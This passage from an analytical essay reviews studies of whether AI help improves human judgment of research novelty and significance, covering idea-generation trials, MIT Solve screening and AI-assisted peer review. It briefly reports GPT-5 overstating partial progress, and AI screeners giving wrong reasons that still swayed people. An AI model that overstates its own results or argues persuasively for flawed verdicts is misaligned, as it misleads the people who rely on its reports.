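Fashion is a particular problem for measuring uplift. If an assistant told the engineer only that a paper's topic is popular this year, she would probably predict its citations better, though she would have learned nothing else about the paper. A model trained to predict citations could use the same shortcut. Citation counts are also a poor measure of how far a paper changed its field. *Comparative Evaluation* cites an analysis by Huang of 8,586 accepted ICLR papers, in which review scores had essentially no correlation (−0.003) with a measure of disruption derived from citation patterns.

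### Carrying out the ideas

A faster and more direct test is to carry out an idea and see how it turns out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Forty-nine each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting a language model, for example to make it more factual. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and another model rewrote all the proposals in one style. Seventy-nine researchers, including some who had written proposals, then rated the proposals without knowing which were AI-written.

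The raters scored the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones, 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers had thought of theirs on the spot. The overall ratings correlated strongly with the ratings for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10).

The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement by the same measure was 66.0% for full papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Si and colleagues think agreement was lower in their study because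 the reviewers had no experimental results to look at.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to other researchers, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. These researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers rated the results, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

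| | Human ideas, before | After | Change | AI ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas went from ahead to slightly behind, though with only 43 projects the final differences were not significant. Luck explains a little of the fall. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had started up to half a point above the average AI idea in the first study, so some decline was to be expected, but their scores for excitement and effectiveness fell by nearly two points.

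The reviewers' comments suggest another explanation, which is that many of them had assumed an idea would work when they rated it before the experiments. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. When a method turned out to be hardly better than simpler ones, reviewers were no longer excited about it. Such a reviewer may have judged significance correctly and been wrong only about whether the method would work. Other reviewers had missed problems that were already in the proposal, such as a weak comparison or the need for a lot of computing power.

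This explanation works less well for novelty, because an idea does not become less new when it fails. Perhaps the first reviewers mistook elaborate proposals for original ones. The AI's proposals were about 30% longer than the human ones, and rewriting them in a common style did not change that. Whatever the cause, a high novelty rating before the experiments did not reliably predict a high rating afterwards.

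The same was true of individual ideas. For novelty, the correlation between the ratings before and after was close to zero for both human and AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas. These figures are very uncertain because each rests on about 20 projects. Low correlations are also unsurprising when a different panel gives the later ratings and reviewers hardly agree with one another even at one time. The figures do not show that early judgments of excitement are worthless, but an experimenter who scores an assisted judge against such ratings may be rewarding the judge for sharing enthusiasm that will not last.

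The later ratings are also only a partial answer key. An experiment can establish whether a method beats its rivals, but whether the result is exciting is still a reviewer's opinion, even if a better informed one.

### Forecasting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested only the factual part. They took pairs of methods that conference papers had compared on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on most of those benchmarks, so each pair has a right answer. To keep the model they tested from simply remembering the result, they used pairs in which at least one method had appeared after its training data ended.

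Twenty-five NLP researchers judged 45 pairs. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. The majority verdict was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact raised this to 60.0%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers, was right on 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, which also covered other areas of AI, it was right on 77%.

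Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to agreement between conference reviewers. But each researcher's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers agreed slightly more than they would by chance, and their shared opinion did not help predict results.

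The comparison with the model is less certain than it looks, because the gap between 64.4% and 48.9% is only seven of the 45 pairs. Wen and colleagues also tried the model on 33 unpublished comparisons from the execution study, and it was right on 21. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The result on the full test is much more certain, though no researchers attempted that test. That result also depended on specialised training, since models without it scored around 50%. Their score was still above the 25% expected from random guessing, because Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model chose correctly both times.

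*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with results from public leaderboards and finds that small models trained for the task match or beat much larger general-purpose models. It does not test whether these forecasts help researchers choose what to work on.

These forecasts let researchers score part of the ability to judge research direction. Choosing a line of research partly means estimating which approach will succeed, and a benchmark result eventually shows whether the estimate was right. Bowkis and colleagues' proposed test on completed research has the same advantage. But Wen and colleagues' task supplies the goal, so forecasting that one jailbreak will beat another doesn't require judging whether anyone should be studying jailbreaks. Researchers also can't score a forecast about an approach that no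 one has tried.

Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box, which people can use to set priorities but not to work through a problem with it. An editor or funder who used it would be deferring to it, but at least its record on similar questions is known.

### Problems whose importance was agreed in advance

Experts sometimes agree that a question matters long before anyone answers it. One example is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of many such products, and the only difference is that some products in the determinant have a minus sign. Computers can compute the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody has found a fast method for the permanent. In the late 1970s the computer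 scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later that day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that for more than four decades researchers had regarded the problem as a "warmup" to proving P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the more famous conjecture that, roughly, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the field's most important so far that year.

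Different evidence supported the result's correctness and its importance. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, had verified Anthropic's proof. The reasons for caring about the result were decades old. Valiant had shown that a fast method for computing the permanent would yield fast methods for a whole class of other problems, and later work tied the permanent even more closely to the field's central questions.

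Someone who looked only at the theorem might easily have underrated it. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

steps. Ignoring the constant hidden in the Ω, this is *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), where the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it grows very slowly. For a table with 134 million rows, the exponent is only 3. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps, so there is still an enormous gap between what the proof rules out and what anyone can do. The theorem matters because of the question it answers, and hardly at all because of the number it supplies.

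This helps an assisted judge. The engineer could not work out why the permanent matters, but an assistant could show her decades of papers about the conjecture. She would need to confirm, perhaps with an expert's help, that the theorem answers the question raised in those papers. She would be relying on the field's opinion, but the assistant could not have invented that opinion to make its case. Such opinions are sometimes explicit, as when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP had become the biggest open problem in mathematics after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and invited anyone who disagreed to comment.

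Even for an agreed problem, the record covers only part of a proof's importance. Mathematicians also value a proof for the methods it gives them, and they cannot judge those until they understand it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean had verified this proof but that apparently no human had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the proof's central construction bizarre and thought a more natural one might exist. She also noticed that the paper proved the conjecture's main applications without using the conjecture. If they were the main reason to want the conjecture, some of its importance now belongs to the proofs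 of those applications.

Agreed problems are also hard to use in an experiment. A judge who recognises a famous conjecture doesn't need help to know that it matters, and an AI assistant has almost certainly read about it. An experimenter could disguise the problem, but that would mean removing the history that showed its importance.

The larger difficulty is that most research introduces its own question. Neither the scheduling paper nor the proposals that the NLP researchers wrote in ten days settled an old conjecture. There is no earlier record of how much an answer would matter, so a judge has to decide whether the question was worth asking as well as whether the paper answered it. The same was once true of the papers in which Valiant introduced the permanent problem. A referee in the 1970s could have checked the proofs, but could not have seen the decades of interest that later established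 the question's importance.

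## Field trials that gave judges AI help on subjective criteria

Funders and conference chairs have to decide long before that kind of record exists, and some have begun giving their judges AI help. Their trials are much closer to real research evaluation than exam questions or detective stories are. But most measured how the help changed what judges did or wrote, not whether it improved their verdicts. In the main exception, outside judges separately rated the same proposals for innovativeness and impact.

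### Screening health ventures

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives money and support to social ventures. In 2024, its Global Health Equity Challenge drew 531 submissions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, picked 48 of them at random to test AI help with the first round of screening, which decides which applications outside reviewers will read. Screeners work through five criteria in order and reject an application at the first failure:

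1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The venture has at least a prototype.
3. It addresses the challenge.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

Solve's staff and regular screeners regard the first and last criteria as subjective and the other three as objective.

OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each proposal on each criterion separately, after seeing one application that had passed and one that had failed the year before. It gave its reasons in about 200 words and estimated the probability that the proposal met the criterion. Lane and colleagues counted anything below 75% as a failure, because Solve wanted to reject more than half of the submissions. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 under that rule.

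The screeners were 72 experts and 156 students or recent graduates. Each screened 10 to 30 proposals under two of three conditions: no advice, GPT-4's verdicts alone, or GPT-4's verdicts with written reasons. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. In every condition, screeners could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the control condition included access to some AI help.

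Screeners made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time without advice, 73% of the time when they saw only its verdict, and 75% of the time when they also saw its reasons. This suggests that the reasons made little difference. These figures are averages, and the results differed between criteria. The table shows how often screeners agreed with GPT-4's decision.

| GPT-4's verdict | Proposals | No advice | Bare verdict | Verdict with reasons |
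|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Adding reasons to GPT-4's advice made no significant difference to how often screeners agreed with it when it failed a proposal on objective criteria, but raised agreement by 12 percentage points when it failed one on subjective criteria. Screeners also adopted GPT-4's type of objection, rejecting about three in seven of these 17 proposals on subjective grounds when they could read the reasons, compared with about one in nine without advice.

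One possible explanation is that people can check whether a venture has a prototype but cannot check whether it deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent argument influences them more on the second question. The design allows other explanations. Lane and colleagues assigned the advice at random, but the type of criterion depended on the proposal, so the comparison is between 11 proposals and 17 different ones. Verdicts without reasons had already brought agreement on the objective failures to 82%, which left little room for reasons to raise it further. Reasons may also be more informative on subjective criteria, because a screener who is told only that a proposal is "not good enough" doesn't know what to look for, as they would if told it had "no prototype".

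### Experts and non-experts

When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective criteria, a verdict alone made experts 12 percentage points more likely to reject it and non-experts 23 points more likely, after adjusting for differences between proposals. A verdict with reasons raised these figures to 27 and 34 points. The two groups did not differ significantly, but the estimates are imprecise enough that non-experts could well have been more easily swayed. The groups did differ when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons, which made non-experts 16 points more likely to pass it and experts only three.

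The 72 "experts" were Solve's staff, reviewers and other affiliates, who knew what the programme looks for but did not necessarily know much about health care. The result therefore suggests that familiarity with a selection process does not keep people from being swayed by persuasive reasons. It is weaker evidence about whether a cardiologist would defer to GPT-4 on a cardiology venture.

Records of mouse clicks from three of the four sessions give some hint of how screeners used the advice. Among those shown GPT-4's reasons for failing an application on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Among those shown only its verdict that an application failed a subjective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with it. Lane and colleagues suggest that people shown only a verdict searched the application to find out what was wrong,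 while people given reasons relied on them. This is plausible, but screeners chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the advice would have had more reason to look around.

### Whether the decisions improved

Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that screeners judged accurately, because nobody had an answer key for the two subjective criteria. GPT-4 was instructed to pass only proposals that clearly met a criterion, whereas Solve's screeners told the researchers that they often give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Screeners passed 68% of proposals without advice, 62% with bare verdicts and 57% with reasons. The advice therefore moved them towards the rejection rate Solve wanted, but strict advice would have done this even if GPT-4 had been poor at telling good proposals from bad ones.

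The trial includes some evidence on quality because MIT Solve judges separately rated the 48 proposals on four qualities, including innovativeness and impact, which are close to novelty and significance. If screeners were choosing well, the proposals they passed should have higher ratings than those they failed. The table shows this gap in rating points, adjusted for some differences between screeners.

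| Judges' rating | No advice | Bare verdicts | Verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Advice brought screeners closer to the judges on every quality, and the gap for innovativeness more than doubled. This is the trials' most direct evidence that AI help can bring people's selections closer to an expert panel's view of novelty and impact. But it doesn't show that the screeners got better at judging proposals themselves, because if GPT-4's verdicts matched the panel's ratings fairly well, they would have improved just by copying it more often. To find out whether their own judgment improved, one would need to score GPT-4 alone against the same panel and then see how screeners did on the proposals it got wrong.

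It is less certain whether the AI's reasons helped or hurt, and Lane and colleagues have described the result differently over time. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* concluded that screeners who saw only the AI's verdicts chose better than those who also saw its reasons and those who had no AI help. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that both kinds of advice improved on unaided screening and that adding reasons gave no further benefit. Wright (2026), in the trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which verdicts alone improved decisions but verdicts with reasons did not.

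The description may keep shifting because the two kinds of advice differ by at most 0.07 points in the table above, not much more than the standard error of a single estimate. The standard errors themselves are probably too small, because 3,002 decisions about 48 proposals contain much less information about quality than decisions about 3,002 different proposals would.

All three versions report that reasons increased compliance without improving selection compared with bare verdicts. If the extra compliance had mostly involved good advice, selection should have improved. According to Wright, screeners given reasons stopped overruling GPT-4 in cases where it was wrong, and so rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced. In the earlier model of an assisted judge, this means a lower *d*. The 2025 version also raises the possibility that reasons make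 people reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. For a funder looking for original work, that risk matters more than the average quality of its selections.

### How far this carries over to research

The two subjective criteria partly measured how well the applicants had written, and were not really about significance. An application could fail the first criterion for being unfinished, not in English or impossible to understand. The fifth criterion was about quality in general, and GPT-4's instructions for it gave one sign of failure, that a reader still did not know what the solution was. The proposals were also for ventures, some already serving patients, and two and a half minutes is much less time than a referee would spend on a paper.

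The objective criteria weren't entirely clear-cut either. Unaided screeners passed 41% of the proposals that GPT-4 failed on those criteria. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* calls a criterion "objective" if Solve's screeners regarded it as factual, but people can disagree about the answer to a question they regard as factual.

MIT Solve later used an AI screener in its 2025 challenges, which drew more than 2,900 applications. The tool passed some applications, failed others and left the rest to staff. According to Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, it halved screening time. The same page describes first-round decisions as relatively objective, and reports that in the research, AI help moved novices toward expert evaluations more than it moved experienced reviewers.

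MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an audit of 80 of the tool's decisions, in which people agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed. The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of the cases where both the tool and staff rejected an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong. Most of these mistakes were about how well an idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology, both supposedly objective matters. Staff judged 63% of the tool's longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, though.

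A verdict can therefore be right while some of the reasons for it are wrong. This makes the reasons a poor guide for a judge, who may overturn a correct verdict after finding a mistake in them or accept a wrong verdict because they seem convincing.

Experiments in which the correct answers are known have had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large study in which people classified items with help from an AI prediction. Adding a written explanation did not meaningfully change their accuracy, however persuasive it was. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

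Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was correct. Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The Solve trial did not include that format, but Lane and colleagues suggest that, on subjective criteria, an AI system should offer several perspectives instead of one confident case. Some of Solve's screeners also wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's.

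No trial has yet varied advice about novelty on its own. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming in or panning out* describes a pilot experiment that comes close. Evaluators will receive AI recommendations about novelty and feasibility either together or one after the other, and the researchers will compare how novel and feasible the selected proposals are.

### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

Conferences have tried AI help on a much larger scale, but mostly to improve the written review. For ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues built a tool that suggested changes to reviewers' finished drafts. It looked for vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. In a randomised trial, it offered feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, which reviewers could ignore.

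About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions in total. The revisions added 80 words on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions afterwards. Thakkar and colleagues did not find that the feedback changed which papers the conference accepted.

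That is hardly surprising, because the tool commented on the review and did not recommend a verdict on the paper. A reviewer who replaces "the experiments are weak" with the name of a missing comparison makes the objection easier to answer, but may still have the same opinion of the paper. The trial shows that AI feedback can help reviewers express their judgments, but it did not test whether those judgments were right.

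It also could not show much about significance in particular. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) notes that ICML scores significance separately from soundness, and NeurIPS scores it separately from quality, whereas ICLR has a "contribution" criterion that can combine novelty, value and fit with the conference. A change in that score could mean that a reviewer had found an earlier paper or had come to care more about the problem.

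Na and Kim divide review comments into those that check a paper against its claims or the field's standards and those that judge the value of its contribution. For example, "This method was previously proposed by someone else" is a check, while "the novelty is insufficient for this venue" is a judgment of value. They had three AI models sort 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The models classed 80.5% of the comments as checking and 17.4% as judging value. In 17% of the reviews, no comment was classed as judging value.

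The true share of value judgments may be even smaller. In a test set of 470 comments, the models labeled 75 as value judgments, but only 51 had that as the most common label among five human annotators. If the models overcounted to the same degree on the full set, about 12% of its comments judged value. Reviewers write many more comments about correctness, so a tool that makes review comments more specific will mostly work on those.

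### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

At the AAAI-26 conference, reviewers and chairs could read an AI review of each paper alongside the human reviews before they made the final decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that wrote the AI reviews, which cost less than a dollar per paper. It examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work during the significance stage. Each review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation.

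Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review, in which they rated statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The table compares the average for AI reviews with the average for human ones.

| Statement about the review | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
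| Suggested improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Contained technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |

The AI reviews had their largest advantage in finding errors and their largest disadvantage in deciding which errors mattered. Written comments also mentioned that the AI reviews had difficulty prioritising issues by significance. A reviewer given 15 true faults still has to decide whether any of them justifies rejecting the paper, and a long list may make that harder.

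None of the eight statements in the table is about the paper's significance or novelty. The system had a stage for significance, but these answers do not show whether people found it useful. The survey also measured opinions, and only those of people who chose to respond. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs, but an author may like a review for reasons that have little to do with whether it helps anyone judge the paper.

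Reviewers and chairs filled out about 1,400 of the questionnaires on AI reviews. In this group, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

Reviewers evidently did not adopt the AI's opinion wholesale, though they had less to adopt than in the Solve trial because the AI gave no score or recommendation. But people are not always aware of what has influenced them, and the survey can't show whether the 13.8% changed their minds for the better. Every paper in the full review phase received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. Withholding the AI review from a random tenth of the papers could at least have shown whether it affected decisions.

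### Two experiments in 2026

The organisers of two other machine learning conferences planned such comparisons for 2026. NeurIPS intended to assign consenting reviewers, separately for each paper, to one of three conditions: no AI help, a chat with a language model with minimal guidance, or a chat with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews for a group of papers, would assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers would also log the conversations, so researchers could see whether reviewers asked the model to explain a proof or to judge the paper's quality. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

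Blind assessment is clearly better than a survey in which everyone knows which review the AI wrote. But the chairs are assessing reviews, and language models are good at making text thorough and well organised. A review can have both qualities and still get a paper's importance wrong. The scores would be more useful for finding out whether AI helps reviewers judge importance, since NeurIPS reviewers rate significance separately from quality.

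ICML compared two policies. Under policy A, reviewers could not use language models. Under policy B, they could use one to explain background, find related work and polish the final text, but could not ask it about the paper's strengths, weaknesses, quality or significance. Reviewers who preferred A always got A, while those who preferred B could be assigned either. The program chairs reserved the right to make some of these assignments at random, to monitor differences in scores and compare outcomes.

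The ICML experiment may be the more informative one for this question. Policy B allows the kind of help that worked best for the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, which was showing them evidence without the assistant's verdict. Because ICML scores soundness and significance separately, the chairs could check whether access to explanations and related work makes reviewers agree more about soundness, significance, or both. If agreement increased only for soundness, that would suggest that disagreements about significance do not come mainly from missing information.

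The comparison covers only reviewers who were willing to use a language model. It estimates the effect of allowing reviewers to use one, rather than the effect of using it, since some people under policy B will not use one and some under policy A may break the rule. ICML also did not commit to publishing the analysis.

### When two reviewers read the same assessment

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to analyse how AI help can make each reviewer more accurate but leave an editor less well informed. A human review is useful to an editor insofar as it adds to what the editor can already learn from the AI assessment. If two reviewers read the same assessment, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same parts of the paper and overlook the same problems. Giving the assessment to only one of them can keep the other's investigation independent while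 still making use of the AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that each reviewer without AI help is right about whether a paper matters 70% of the time, and that these reviewers make their mistakes independently. Reading the AI assessment raises a reviewer's accuracy to 80%, but for 15 papers in 100, the assessment contains an error that misleads everyone who reads it. Two reviewers judge each paper, and when they disagree, the editor follows a third reviewer who has no AI help.

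| Who reads the assessment | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Editor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 49% | 9% | 42% | 78% |
| One reviewer | 56% | 6% | 38% | 83% |
| Both reviewers | 75% | 15% | 9% | 82% |

When both reviewers read the assessment, they disagree far less often, which makes the process look much more reliable. But for 15% of papers, both give the same wrong verdict, and the editor has no reason to ask for another opinion. This falls to 6% when only one reviewer reads the assessment. The editor's overall accuracy is about the same either way, and giving the assessment to both avoids many third reviews, so a journal short of reviewers might still prefer that. If the assessment were worse, the case for giving it to only one reviewer, or neither, would be stronger.

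The choice also depends on how reviewers already use AI in private. If many of them consult tools that make similar errors, their reviews are already not independent. Gans argues that an official assessment could then help by replacing some of that private use, though giving it to one reviewer may still be better than giving it to both. Even an assessment withheld until the reviews are in can still influence them, because reviewers who know in advance what it will check may put their effort elsewhere.

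Gans proposes that journals randomly vary who receives the assessment and compare how often reviewers disagree, which does not require knowing any paper's true quality. The invented figures show how this could work. Call an unaided reviewer's accuracy *q* and an assisted reviewer's accuracy *x*. Two unaided reviewers disagree on 42% of papers, and a pair with one assisted reviewer disagrees on 38%, so

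$$2q(1-q) = 0.42 \quad\text{and}\quad q(1-x) + (1-q)x = 0.38$$

Assuming unaided reviewers do better than chance, this gives *q* = 0.7 and *x* = 0.8. If two assisted reviewers made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of papers. They actually disagree on only 9%, so they share many of their mistakes.

The 2026 experiments could supply data of this kind. NeurIPS assigned conditions separately for each reviewer and paper. At ICML, a paper could have reviewers under both policies if its authors allowed policy B. Neither conference gave all reviewers the same AI report, but reviewers who ask similar models similar questions may get similar answers.

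The calculation depends on unaided reviewers making independent mistakes about a question that has a right answer. That is a reasonable approximation when they check a proof for flaws, but less so when they judge significance, because they may share a bias or reasonably want different things from research. If an AI assessment led two reviewers with different priorities to apply the same standard, they would disagree less, but the editor would lose one of two legitimate views of the paper.

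## Novelty: what a literature search can settle

Judging novelty involves two questions. The first is whether somebody has already published the result, a matter of fact that an assistant can settle by finding the earlier paper. The second is whether the result is a large or non-obvious step beyond earlier work, and experts may still disagree about that after reading everything relevant.

### One result, two questions

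The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. One of them, which he published with Ronald Graham in 1980, is about the numbers in the middle of Pascal's triangle: 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and so on. They asked whether there are only finitely many ways to multiply some of these numbers together and get the same product from a different selection. In early 2026 Aletheia, a research system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, showed that there are infinitely many. The smallest example in its solution is

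$$\binom{6}{3}\binom{8}{4}\binom{100}{50} = \binom{4}{2}\binom{12}{6}\binom{98}{49}$$

The engineer could check this with a calculator. The four small terms are 20, 70, 6 and 924, and the 50th number in the sequence is exactly 3.96 times the 49th. Both 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 equal 5,544. A few lines of algebra show that the pattern continues forever.

The solution was correct but not new. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that it essentially matches a question from a Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. People discussed that question on an online forum in 2012. Anyone who can follow the algebra can compare the two.

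Suppose nobody had found the old test, and someone had to judge how big a step the solution was. One mathematician might say that it needs only one formula and some school algebra. Another might reply that the question had been in print for over forty years and that the hard part was guessing which numbers to try. Both would be right, and no document could settle the disagreement. One commenter on the forum called the problem "too easy", but by the standards of olympiad candidates.

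### Solutions that were already in print

This problem is number 397 on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023 to track which Erdős problems people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open by August 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it."

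In October 2025, OpenAI staff overlooked this distinction in public. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened. On 12 October, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by discovering that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then announced that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom did not know about. The Decoder notes that Weil's post no longer exists.

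GPT-5's search was more impressive than Olson (2025) allowed in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, which concluded that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives the researchers' own account. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated so that the researchers could verify it. The researchers saw no invented references, though GPT-5 was sometimes too enthusiastic about partial progress.

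The same division of labour helped the fact-checkers and law students. But checking what the assistant finds is not always easy. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary. The theorem covers the problem only if the paper's definition of one technical term allows functions with certain singularities. An outsider might need an expert to confirm that it does.

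It is easier to mistake an old result for a new one when nobody has found the earlier paper. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed to be new. Quanta Magazine reports that another user of the site corrected them a few hours later, because Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto accepted this at once. The proof's correctness was no evidence of its novelty, which a single reference was enough to rule out.

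Experts make the same mistake. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question on error-correcting codes they had been curious about for years. It eventually produced an elegant proof of half the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years before. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, but GPT-5 Pro named his paper when asked in a fresh session what was known about the question. It therefore seems wise to ask an assistant about a result's history separately from asking for the result.

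### Seven hundred problems marked open

Feng and colleagues tried this on a larger scale by giving Aletheia 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia filtered its own answers, and human experts graded 200 of those that remained.

| Experts' assessment | Answers |
|---|---|
| Graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 |
| Meaningfully correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
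| Meaningfully correct and apparently new | 4 |

The 50 answers that were only technically correct fit the wording of a problem but didn't answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Two of the four new answers solved only part of a problem. The study's abstract counts five new solutions and eight old ones, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) repeats those figures. But the study's own classification gives four and nine, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also counts four new solutions.

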